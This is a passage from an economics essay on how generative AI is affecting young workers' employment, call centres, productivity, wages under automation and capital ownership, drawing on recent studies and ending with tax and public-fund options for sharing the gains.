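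Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. A year earlier, this gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4 percent.

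Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline was steepest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and there was no clear decline in those where people mainly use it as an assistant. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the shortfall would be roughly 1 percent of all jobs in the sample, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and only a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups.

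### Other possible causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. Some economists think interest rates explain them better. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and firms that want to shrink often stop hiring first, which hurts people just starting out.

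The study gives this explanation limited support. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed groups at about 18 percentage points, and the gap kept widening after rates began to fall. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work.

If companies hired too many people during the pandemic and later corrected the mistake, that could explain only part of the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the result. But exposed occupations in general did unusually well in 2020, when young people's employment in them rose 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen about 30 points, of which a return to normal could explain the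 first 13.

The result weakens most when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, which halves the gap to 9 points. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared. But AI is also particularly good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, so this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect.

The ADP firms are also unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, which is within the margin of error. The two sources give very similar results for professional services, information and finance, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found work at firms outside the ADP sample.

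*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) looks for the same pattern in public data. In records from 21 states, employment of young workers in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent in relative terms, after allowing for changes among older workers and in other industries. The same calculation gives 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession, before generative AI existed. But older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, and this time they apparently have not. A household survey gives a relative decline of 12 percent, but only 2 percent when the data are weighted in another reasonable way.

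AI probably accounts for some of the decline, because the drop is largest where people use AI to automate work and because it continued after interest rates fell. But 19 percent is too high an estimate of AI's effect on young Americans in exposed occupations generally.

### Firms and workers that use AI

A study of exposed occupations cannot show whether the firms that stopped hiring were using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations such as accounting, software development and teaching. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived:

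effect = (change among users) − (change among non-users).

The comparison removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a rise in interest rates. The average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

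Workers can save time without a change in their pay or hours. About 85 percent of Danish users said they spent the saved time on other tasks in the same job. A few used chatbots to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. However, ambitious people may be more likely both to use chatbots and to change jobs.

This is the most careful evidence against a large early effect, but the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. The method also misses anything that affects users and non-users alike. If an accounting firm without AI loses clients to one with it, or stops recruiting because it expects to need fewer juniors, the comparison understates AI's effect.

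*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found that between October 2022 and February 2026, private employment in Norway grew by 0.1 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3 percent in the least exposed.

American studies of individual firms conflict. Meng and Chen cite one that finds slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, while Windfall Trust describes research by Ramp and Revelio Labs in which adopters hired more people, including juniors. Firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, which would make its effect on employment look better than it is.

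### Call centres

Customer support should be one of the first occupations to shrink. In the trial described earlier, agents with AI resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. If every call centre achieved the same gain and the number of issues stayed the same, the industry would need about 13 percent fewer agents.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62, going back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in line with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing.

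That comparison makes a general slowdown an unlikely cause, although it doesn't rule out other changes specific to customer service. Of the customer service workers who change jobs in these countries, 10.8 percent move into better-paid technical or customer-success work, while half move into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

In the Philippines, by contrast, the outsourcing industry has grown. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts that growth with a prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that customer support would be "totally gone". Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment in the Philippine industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Growth averaged 7 or 8 percent a year, but about two thirds of the period came before ChatGPT,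 so the average doesn't show how fast the industry has grown since.

One explanation may be that AI helps companies move the work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that better language tools make it easier to trade labour between countries. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings, for example, raised international exports by 17.5 percent. A company that replaces 100 American agents with 80 Filipino ones adds 80 jobs in the Philippines but leaves 20 fewer worldwide. Another, perhaps weaker, explanation is that companies offer more support as it gets cheaper. If each agent handles 25 percent more calls, employment rises only if the number of calls grows by more than 25 percent. The worldwide decline suggests that demand has not grown that much.

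### National employment and layoffs

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent only because 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year and prices 3.7 percent, so average real pay fell.

The labour force shrank by about a million people in a year, and some analysts think firms are hiring little because few people are available. But a shortage of workers should make pay rise quickly, and wage growth is the slowest in more than five years. Weak demand for workers is probably part of the reason hiring is low. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links this weak demand to high interest rates and inflation.

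White-collar employment has been weak for longer. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The fall began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms had reorganised any work around AI, so AI is unlikely to have caused all of it.

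Employers attributed about 40 percent of layoffs in May 2026 to AI, up from 4.5 percent in 2025, according to Windfall Trust. AI's use in business can hardly have grown that fast, so employers have probably also changed how they explain layoffs, possibly because investors would rather hear about AI than about falling sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also questions whether labour data support these claims.

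Even honest explanations would not show AI's net effect on employment. They leave out the junior workers firms never hired, and this reduced hiring seems to be the main way exposed occupations are shrinking. They also leave out jobs that AI creates. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, a month when construction employment rose by 8,000. But many data-centre construction jobs will end when the centres are built, so even a full count of them would not show AI's lasting effect.

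### Productivity

With so little job growth, almost any growth in output appears as higher output per worker. The economist Andrew Husby, whom Rainey quotes, describes a "new normal" in which jobs grow slowly and productivity accounts for more of the growth in output.

Higher output per worker does not show that AI is making people more productive. Suppose a firm has 90 experienced workers who each produce 100 units and 10 juniors who each produce 50. Average output is 95 units. If the firm stops employing juniors, the average rises to 100, a gain of about 5 percent, although nobody works faster and total output has fallen. New equipment, including data centres, also raises output per worker.

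AI's direct contribution is probably too small to detect in national figures. The rough estimate given earlier was 0.3 percent since 2024, or a little over 0.1 percentage points a year. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey in which firms reported widespread use of AI but little effect on employment or productivity.

Productivity might also look worse before it improves. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and the firm then assigns five of them to organise its records and train staff to use AI. Output falls to 95 units, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent, even though the firm is building something valuable that official statistics mostly don't count. Later the five return to their old work, and with AI's help the firm produces 110 units. Measured productivity has risen almost 16 percent from its low point, but the real gain over the original 100 units is 10 percent. Economists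 call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape it makes on a graph.

Danish employers are paying for training and for checking AI's work without any visible effect on earnings or hours. This could mean that a J-curve is starting or that the spending is wasted. A J-curve could also explain only a limited shortfall in measured output. If firms across the economy spent 1 percent of working time preparing for AI, the figures would understate output by about 1 percent.

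### What GDP misses

GDP mostly counts things that people pay for. If a family stops paying an accountant $300 and prepares its tax return with a free chatbot, GDP falls by up to $300, although the family still has its tax return. According to Windfall Trust, the economist Carl Frey argues that AI may lead people to do more tasks like this themselves, which would reduce the demand for paid work.

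GDP leaves out some of the value people get from AI, but probably not enough to hide a transformation of the economy. If 100 million Americans each got $20 a month more in value from AI than they pay for it, the total would be $24 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of GDP. At $200 a month, it would still be less than 1 percent.

### A small effect or an early one

Korinek and colleagues point out that the muted effects so far could mean either that AI's effect is small or that a very large one is just beginning. Suppose AI has raised output by 0.3 percent. If it keeps adding a little over 0.1 percentage points a year, the total will be about 0.4 percent next year and 0.9 percent in five years. If the effect instead doubles every year, it will be 0.6 percent next year and almost 10 percent in five years. Next year, the two paths would differ by only 0.2 percent of output, which is less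 than many ordinary revisions to GDP.

Other measurements could separate the two possibilities sooner.

| Measurement | If the effect stays small | If a large effect is beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | Levels off at a few percent | Keeps growing quickly, past 10 percent |
| Employment in exposed occupations | The gap for young workers stops widening | The gap spreads to experienced workers |
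| Dismissals | Stay low | Rise, and office workers take longer to find new jobs |
| Output per worker at firms that use AI heavily | Grows about as fast as at similar firms | Grows faster, including outside the technology industry |
| Prices of services such as bookkeeping and translation | Move with other prices | Fall relative to other prices |
| Labour share | Stays near 60 percent | Falls year after year |

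The share of work done with AI should change first, because people have to use AI before it can affect anything else. A rise in that share alone would not show a large economic effect, since people could use AI for a lot of work and gain little from it. Dismissals and the gap for young workers could also grow because of a recession, so those changes would be much better evidence of AI's effect if they were largest at the firms that use it most.

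## Whether people would still earn good wages

A falling labour share does not by itself mean falling pay, because average pay also depends on how much the economy produces:

average pay = output per worker × labour share.

Suppose an economy produces $150,000 per worker and workers receive 60 percent of it. The other rows show some ways the economy could change.

| Output per worker | Labour share | Average pay |
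|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 60% | $90,000 |
| $300,000 | 45% | $135,000 |
| $1.5 million | 10% | $150,000 |
| $1.5 million | 3% | $45,000 |
| $15 million | 1% | $150,000 |

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, but the labour share falls to 45 percent, so total pay is nearly the same. Because fewer people have jobs, pay per employed person is about 9 percent higher.

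Economists agree much more about the labour share than about wages, which Trammell and Korinek conclude could rise or fall under full automation.

### When machines are plentiful

Under standard assumptions, machines able to do any job would not drive wages down, though many people expect them to. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners of capital. AI then lets the same people and machines produce $103. If investors can easily build more machines, competition keeps the return on each machine where it was. The owners still receive $40, so the workers receive the other $63.

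Caselli and Manning (2019) show in *Robot Arithmetic* that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in the past. This result applies only to the average. In a forum post titled *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell (2025) gives an example in which people with one kind of skill gain while everyone else's pay may fall.

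Robots that could do everything people do would be like a wave of immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. If the numbers of workers, tools and factories all double, each worker has as much equipment as before and earns the same. This assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all labour and capital doubles output. Trammell works out how wages respond to a large increase in capital under this and other assumptions.

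| If labour and capital both double, output | People still complement machines a little | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for today's economy. But the table also assumes that capital is plentiful and all alike, and wages can fall if either assumption fails.

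### When capital is slow to expand

When a machine takes over a task, the pay for that task goes to the machine's owner, even if automating it saves little money. Firms then want many more machines. If manufacturers can't build them quickly, rental prices rise, and the extra payments to owners can exceed the productivity gain, which leaves less for wages. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation that displaces people but saves little "so-so automation".

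Korinek and colleagues derive an approximate condition for the average wage to rise:

ε > (1/s_L) × [s_K − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ))].

Here ε is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental price rises by 1 percent, s_L and s_K are the labour and capital shares, and σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. The share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone is ψ, the number of new human tasks per automated task is ρ, and a is the productivity gain in logarithms.

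With the values from Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, the right-hand side is about 1.3. They assume an ε of 3, so the average wage rises, but by only 1.9 percent. It would rise by 5.5 percent if investors supplied unlimited capital at an unchanged return. If ε were 1, the average wage would fall slightly.

How much AI cuts the cost of the work it is used for matters just as much. With ε at 3 and the scenario's other values unchanged, the average wage falls if AI cuts that cost by less than about 22 percent. If AI only assisted people and never replaced them, the average wage would rise no matter how little the capital stock grew.

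A shortage of machines should eventually end, because people can build more of them. But it could last for years if AI kept taking over new tasks faster than investors could pay for the machines.

### When capital moves away from workers

Wages can also fall because investors find higher returns elsewhere than in equipping workers. Acemoglu (2024) points out that more capital reliably raises wages only if it does not change the techniques firms use.

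Trammell and Korinek give an example with two ways of producing goods. Robots can work alone, or people can work with equipment. Investors put money into whichever earns more, so when robots improve, they stop replacing some of the equipment that people use. The equipment that remains is scarce enough to earn as much as a robot does, and each worker has less of it. Wages then follow

wage ∝ B × A^(−α/(1−α)),

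where A is the productivity of robots, B is the productivity of people and α is capital's share of income in the work that people do. If α is 40 percent, doubling the productivity of robots lowers wages by 37 percent. If robots improve by 3 percent a year, people must improve by more than 2 percent a year for wages to rise.

The current shortage of memory chips is a small example, since data centres are outbidding the makers of office computers. The effect on wages would be much weaker if the same inventions improved both robots and people's tools. Trammell shows that wages rise if the technology behind both improves at the same rate.

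### When land is scarce

Scarce land can hold down wages as well as growth. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and landowners receive 5 percent of income, a hundredfold increase in the combined workforce of people and machines lowers wages by about 21 percent. If landowners receive 10 percent, wages fall by about 37 percent.

Wages need not fall if people complement machines even a little. In Trammell and Korinek's model, when all technological progress makes capital more productive, wages rise if

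ρ < 1 − land's share of income,

where ρ now measures how well machines replace people and equals one if they do so perfectly. With a land share of 5 percent, the condition holds as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. That is a very high elasticity, so scarce land lowers wages only if machines are extremely good replacements for people.

But these wages are measured in goods, and people also need somewhere to live. In the first example, output rises 79-fold, and so does the rent on each plot of land. A worker whose wage buys 21 percent fewer goods can therefore rent only a hundredth as much land as before. Tall buildings and cheap transport would reduce the problem, but someone who earns only a wage would still compete for space with data centres and solar farms.

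### The race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) combines several of these effects in one model. In the model, AI automates tasks starting with those that need the least computation, and people do the rest. At first automation raises wages, because people concentrate on fewer tasks and have plenty of machines to support them. But as the tasks left for people run out, too many workers crowd into them and wages fall.

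People remain scarcer than machines, and so better paid, only while

machines / workers > automated tasks / human tasks,

with machines measured by how many people's work they do. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker. Once AI has automated 10 of every 11 tasks, the remaining human tasks no longer need everybody. Some people have to do work that machines can also do, for what a machine earns. Since all workers in the model are interchangeable, everyone's pay falls to that level.

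Wages can therefore collapse before full automation. In a version of this example where tasks are very poor substitutes for each other, wages rise until AI has automated about 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent, so past pay would give workers little warning.

Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
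|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

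Wages recover in the last scenario because the stock of machines catches up with automation and people become scarce again. If some tasks always remain for people, long-run wages depend on how fast automation proceeds compared with how fast capital grows. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, wages grow fastest, at 18 percent a year, when AI takes over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Wage growth is 6 percent when AI takes over 15 percent of those tasks a year, and zero when it takes over more than 18 percent.

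These limits are high because the calibration lets capital grow by 18 percent a year. If capital could grow by only 4 percent a year, wages would rise fastest at an automation rate of 2 percent and would stop rising at 4 percent. These rates are close to the ones in Jones and Tonetti's two simulations. The same rate of automation could therefore be good or bad for workers, depending on how quickly people build machines.

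The size of the collapse is much less certain. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, full automation leaves wages at about 36 percent of their starting level. Trammell objects that they had no particular reason for how they extended today's production function to an economy where machines replace people perfectly. Other choices fit today's data equally well and give completely different wages. His objection seems right, so the model is better evidence that wages could fall suddenly than of how far they would fall.

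Korinek and Suh also find that automated research can restart wage growth after a collapse by making both people and machines more productive. Scarce minerals or land can end wage growth. If 10 percent of income goes to their owners, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years. A government could keep wages rising by limiting automation, but in the baseline AGI scenario the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have without the limits.

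### Paying people what it costs to replace them

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what people would earn long after AI had learned to do all work. He assumes computing power keeps growing without limit, and divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. If the amount of bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, stayed fixed, either output would stop growing or that work would become infinitely valuable. The amount of supplementary work, which may include crafts and hospitality, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows.

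Machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because computing power is more useful elsewhere. In both cases, nobody pays a person more than it would cost to replace them:

highest wage = computing power needed to replace the person × value of a unit of computing power.

In Restrepo's model, the value of each unit of computing power settles at a constant level. If replacing a designer takes ten units and each can produce $6,000 of output a year, the designer can earn at most $60,000, even if the economy acquires a thousand times as many computers. Labour's share of income meanwhile falls towards zero. Suppose the brain performs 10^18 operations a second, which is a high estimate, and the population is 8 billion. Once the world's computers could do 10^30 operations a second, a billion times Restrepo's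 figure for today, labour would receive at most 0.8 percent of income.

Restrepo nevertheless claims that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level. Suppose 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they used to. With constant returns, they would produce 1 percent of what the old economy did. If they earned less than that in the new economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges work to produce as much as possible, so they must earn at least as much as before.

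The argument is valid, but it assumes that workers could recreate the old economy by themselves. They would also need land, energy and equipment, and they would have to compete with the AGI economy for all three. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if other resources are scarce, but he replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and income from land combined would still rise.

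That reply does not apply to someone who owns no land. Suppose wages are $95 and rents are $5 before AGI, and wages are $80 and rents are $40 afterwards. Total income rises from $100 to $120, but a tenant who lives on wages loses 16 percent of their income, even before paying the higher rent.

Restrepo's starting point is also an economy with no computing power. In *Discussion*, a comment on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partly automated economy to full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of people's work. A computer programmer today might compare AGI wages with her current salary, not with what she could earn in a world without computers.

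Individual workers could earn less even if total wages rose. Restrepo finds that pay changes gradually if computing power is the main limit on automation, because firms can replace people only as fast as they add computing power. If the main limit is which tasks AI can do, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that kept their skill scarce.

### Comparative advantage and horses

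Some economists expect people to keep working because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or tend 2 gardens in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or tend 1 garden. Each garden the AI tends means 50 fewer reports, while each garden the person tends means only one fewer. Both sides gain if the person tends the gardens and the AI writes the reports.

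Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the person any minimum pay. If a report sells for 10 cents, the gardener can earn up to $5 an hour, because the AI could write 50 reports in the time it would take to tend the garden itself. If better robots let the AI tend 50 gardens an hour, it could write only two reports in the time it takes to tend one. The person still has a comparative advantage in gardening but can earn no more than 20 cents an hour. An employer may not hire anyone at that rate if supervising and insuring a worker costs more than 20 cents an hour.

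In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin describe a version of the argument in which AGI trades with people as people might trade with ants. AGI would have better things to do than the work people can do, so it might pay people to do that work. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise. When one side is much larger, it can do both kinds of work and set the price of each, so people would be paid what it costs machines to do the same work.

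Horses had a comparative advantage too, but a working horse also had to earn the cost of its feed and stable, and many no longer did once tractors and lorries became cheap enough. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses has never approached zero. Demand for an old-fashioned service can therefore survive a better machine, but it may not be large enough to employ everybody who used to provide the service.

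Whether people can live on their wages depends on prices as well as pay. Machines would probably make food and manufactured goods much cheaper, so a person could live on less, but housing might not get cheaper if land became scarce. In a comment on Trammell's post, Matthew Barnett calls the conditions for wages to fall below subsistence fairly plausible. The main conditions are that machines replace people almost perfectly and that resources limit output. Trammell takes no position on how likely this is, but he thinks wages could also fall if capital moved away from workers.

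### Services that people want from people

Wages could stay well above the cost of a machine if customers insist on a person. Korinek expects this in childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and in overseeing AI. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu expect people to earn money from status and human connection, and from checking machines' work and accepting legal responsibility for it.

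Restrepo doubts that many customers would keep insisting on human workers. He imagines an AI therapist that knows a patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never gets tired, and asks whether the patient would still want a person. His argument is persuasive when people mainly want a result, such as a correct diagnosis, but weaker when they value the human effort itself. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sports, where spectators pay to see athletes struggle and achieve.

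Some of these jobs may disappear later. Korinek and Suh call work that society chooses to keep human "nostalgic jobs", such as those of judges and priests. But if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it might become hard to defend leaving decisions to people. Customers may also become unable to tell a human provider from a robot.

Nobody has a good estimate of how large demand for human services would be, but it is easy to calculate how large it would need to be to keep total pay at its current level. Workers now receive 60 percent of income. If output doubled, pay for human services would have to be 30 percent of income. If output rose tenfold, 6 percent would be enough, and after a hundredfold rise, 0.6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that people prefer human work for perhaps 5 to 10 percent of tasks. If the people doing those tasks received the same share of income, a tenfold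 rise in output would leave total pay between 17 percent lower and 67 percent higher than now.

As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment, according to Thompson and colleagues. That is mildly encouraging for wages, because people provide most of these services today. But it doesn't show that customers will still want human teachers or nurses once machines can do the same work.

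The money might also reach only a few people. Spending on childcare supports far more jobs than the same spending on sport, because a childminder can look after only a few children while millions of people can watch the same football match. Even very rich customers have only 24 hours a day to enjoy other people's attention. If one household in a hundred received almost all the income, it would need to buy the services of the other 99 to keep everyone in work.

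## Who would own the gains, and how they could be shared

As the labour share of an economy's income falls, a household's income depends more on what it owns. If output rises by a third while the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, workers' total income stays the same (0.45 × 1.33 = 0.60 of the old output). The whole increase goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 83 percent.

| Household | Income before | Income after |
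|---|---|---|
| Lives on wages | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Lives on capital and pays for its share of the new machines | $90,000 | $165,000 |
| Lives on capital and buys no new machines | $90,000 | $105,000 |

The last row uses Korinek and colleagues' assumption about how readily people supply capital. Each existing machine then earns only 16 percent more, and most of the gain goes to whoever pays for new machines. In principle, those investors could be people who live on wages.

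Governments may have very little time to respond. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario in which output ends up 35 percent higher after thirty years and the entire gain goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a similar shift is complete by 2030.

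### Saving and ownership

Saving spreads ownership as long as people earn wages. Someone who has $100,000 in shares, earns $90,000, saves a tenth of those wages and reinvests a 7 percent return becomes 16 percent richer in a year. Someone with $10 million who earns the same rate of return and spends 40 percent of it becomes only 4.2 percent richer. If wages disappear, the first person has only the $7,000 return to live on and must start selling shares, while the larger fortune keeps growing, and grows relative to the economy if the economy expands by less than 4.2 percent a year. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds on work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, who link automation to inequality through this kind of gap between returns and growth.

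Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation stops needing workers' savings. They call this point breakaway, and it comes when

saving from the income of machines and AI ≥ investment needed to continue automating.

Suppose workers save 10 percent of their income, owners save 40 percent, and continued automation requires investing 22 percent of output. If the labour share is 60 percent, owners save 16 percent of output and workers supply the other 6. If it falls to 45 percent, owners save 22 percent of output and can fund all the investment themselves. Breakaway can therefore happen while people still do much of the work. More automation can bring breakaway closer even if it lowers output, as long as enough income moves to the owners.

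Workers can still buy shares after breakaway, but investment no longer depends on their savings. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors, expecting wages to shrink, may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth having. Their model assigns a saving rate to each type of income and does not follow individual households, so it can't predict how many workers become owners.

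The wage-earning household needs another $30,000 a year for its income to keep up with output. The table gives a rough estimate of how many years it would have to save to get that from investments, if it starts with nothing and reinvests all returns.

| Share of pay saved | 4% return | 7% return | 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | 30 | 21 |
| 10% | 37 | 22 | 15 |
| 20% | 25 | 14 | 10 |

Saving a tenth of pay for thirty years would be enough at a 7 percent return but not at 4 percent. No realistic saving rate would be enough by 2030. Even the thirty-year case assumes that the household stays employed and never has to spend its savings. The household must also be able to buy the assets that gain most before their prices reflect the gains, but small investors often can't buy shares in private companies.

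*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages in the United States. Even if it does, inequality would widen because capital ownership is so uneven.

### Competition among firms and countries

Households that own no assets can still gain if competition pushes prices down. Suppose AI can review a contract with $1 of computing, and the work used to cost $200. If several companies offer equally good models, the price falls towards $1 and customers keep nearly all of the saving. A company with no rivals could charge $199. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year, which suggests that sellers have little power to keep prices up once an ability is no longer new. Companies with the newest models can earn more until rivals catch up.

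Competition between models helps customers less if the models depend on something scarce. When chip factories can't expand, AI companies bid against each other and the chipmakers keep the profit. A company with exclusive data, such as millions of patient records, can also charge far more than its costs.

AI may change how large a firm can grow. A firm normally stops expanding when managing more work internally costs more than buying it from outside. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the economic transformation depends on how well AI agents coordinate, as well as on their individual skills. Past some threshold, Imas writes, AI could remove the usual limit on firm size. He expects the effects to appear in wages before market structure, so today's level of competition is only weak reassurance that firms won't outgrow that limit.

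High profits and high returns on equipment call for different remedies. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the economist Matthew Rognlie found that much of the past rise in capital's share of income came from housing and markups (prices above cost). If AI profits come mostly from markups, stronger competition would raise what wages can buy without a tax or transfer.

Countries that import AI face a similar problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht argues that countries without their own frontier models will by default get the risks and few of the benefits. That seems too pessimistic if suppliers compete, because a country can benefit from cheap imported AI as it does from cheap imported electronics. But if foreign AI replaces work that earned $100 billion in local wages, and the suppliers charge $60 billion, customers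 save $40 billion while the government loses the tax on those wages and may be unable to tax the suppliers' profit.

Countries could buy shares in foreign AI companies or seek an international agreement to share the gains. Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* lists a proposal by Anna Yelizarova of Windfall Trust for a "global dividend" that would share the gains across borders. Getting the countries that own the AI to pay would be difficult.

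In the model from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), national ownership of a larger share of automation profits partly protects wealthy households, including low-skilled ones, but it does not prevent losses for people who have little wealth and whose jobs are exposed to automation.

### Taxing capital, consumption or computing power

Governments would lose revenue if income moved from pay to capital under today's tax rules. Dynan and colleagues assume that the US government would collect about 15 percent of AI's extra capital income, compared with an average rate of 25.9 percent for the richest fifth. If all the gains went to capital, federal debt after thirty years would be lower by 49 percent of GDP than without AI's extra growth. If the same people received some of the gains as wages, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP.

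Raising taxes on capital income is the most direct response, but it discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prefer consumption taxes as pay shrinks. With a 25 percent tax on purchases, $100 buys $80 of goods today. If you invest the $100 at 7 percent, it buys $85.60 of goods next year, so the return from waiting is still 7 percent. A 50 percent tax on investment income would cut that return to 3.5 percent. People would then build fewer machines, which could also lower wages.

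The main weakness of a consumption tax is that very rich people spend little of their income, so they could put off most of the tax for decades while their wealth kept growing. The tax also takes a larger share of income from poor households, although Korinek and Lockwood would offset this by paying everyone an equal amount from the revenue.

They would also tax rents, meaning returns above what an investor needs to go ahead with a project. In theory such a tax doesn't discourage investment, but rents are hard to identify. Suppose ten investors each put $10 million into AI companies. Nine lose everything and one gets $110 million back. The winner's profit looks like a rent, but the group as a whole earned only 10 percent, and the investors might not have taken the risk without the chance of such a large profit.

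If a factory pays a tax on computing power, the tax raises the cost of production and discourages useful investment. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, only when consumers use them. They would save taxes on computing equipment for a later stage, when AI systems might use most resources for purposes such as building more AI, leaving little for human consumers.

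At that stage, they treat AI's capital as something to harvest, where taking too much now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent. If the capital were worth four times annual output, the tax would raise 16 percent of output. At a discount rate of 1 percent, it would raise only 4 percent, so the revenue depends heavily on the discount rate, which economists dispute. Governments would also need to be able to enforce the tax on autonomous AI systems.

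### Public funds, shares and cash

In the two-household example, workers' total income would keep up with output if they received another 15 percent of output. To provide this, the government could tax an extra 27 percent of capital income and pay it out, or a public fund could own 27 percent of all capital and pay dividends. Both would pay people the same amount, before accounting for depreciation and any change in investment.

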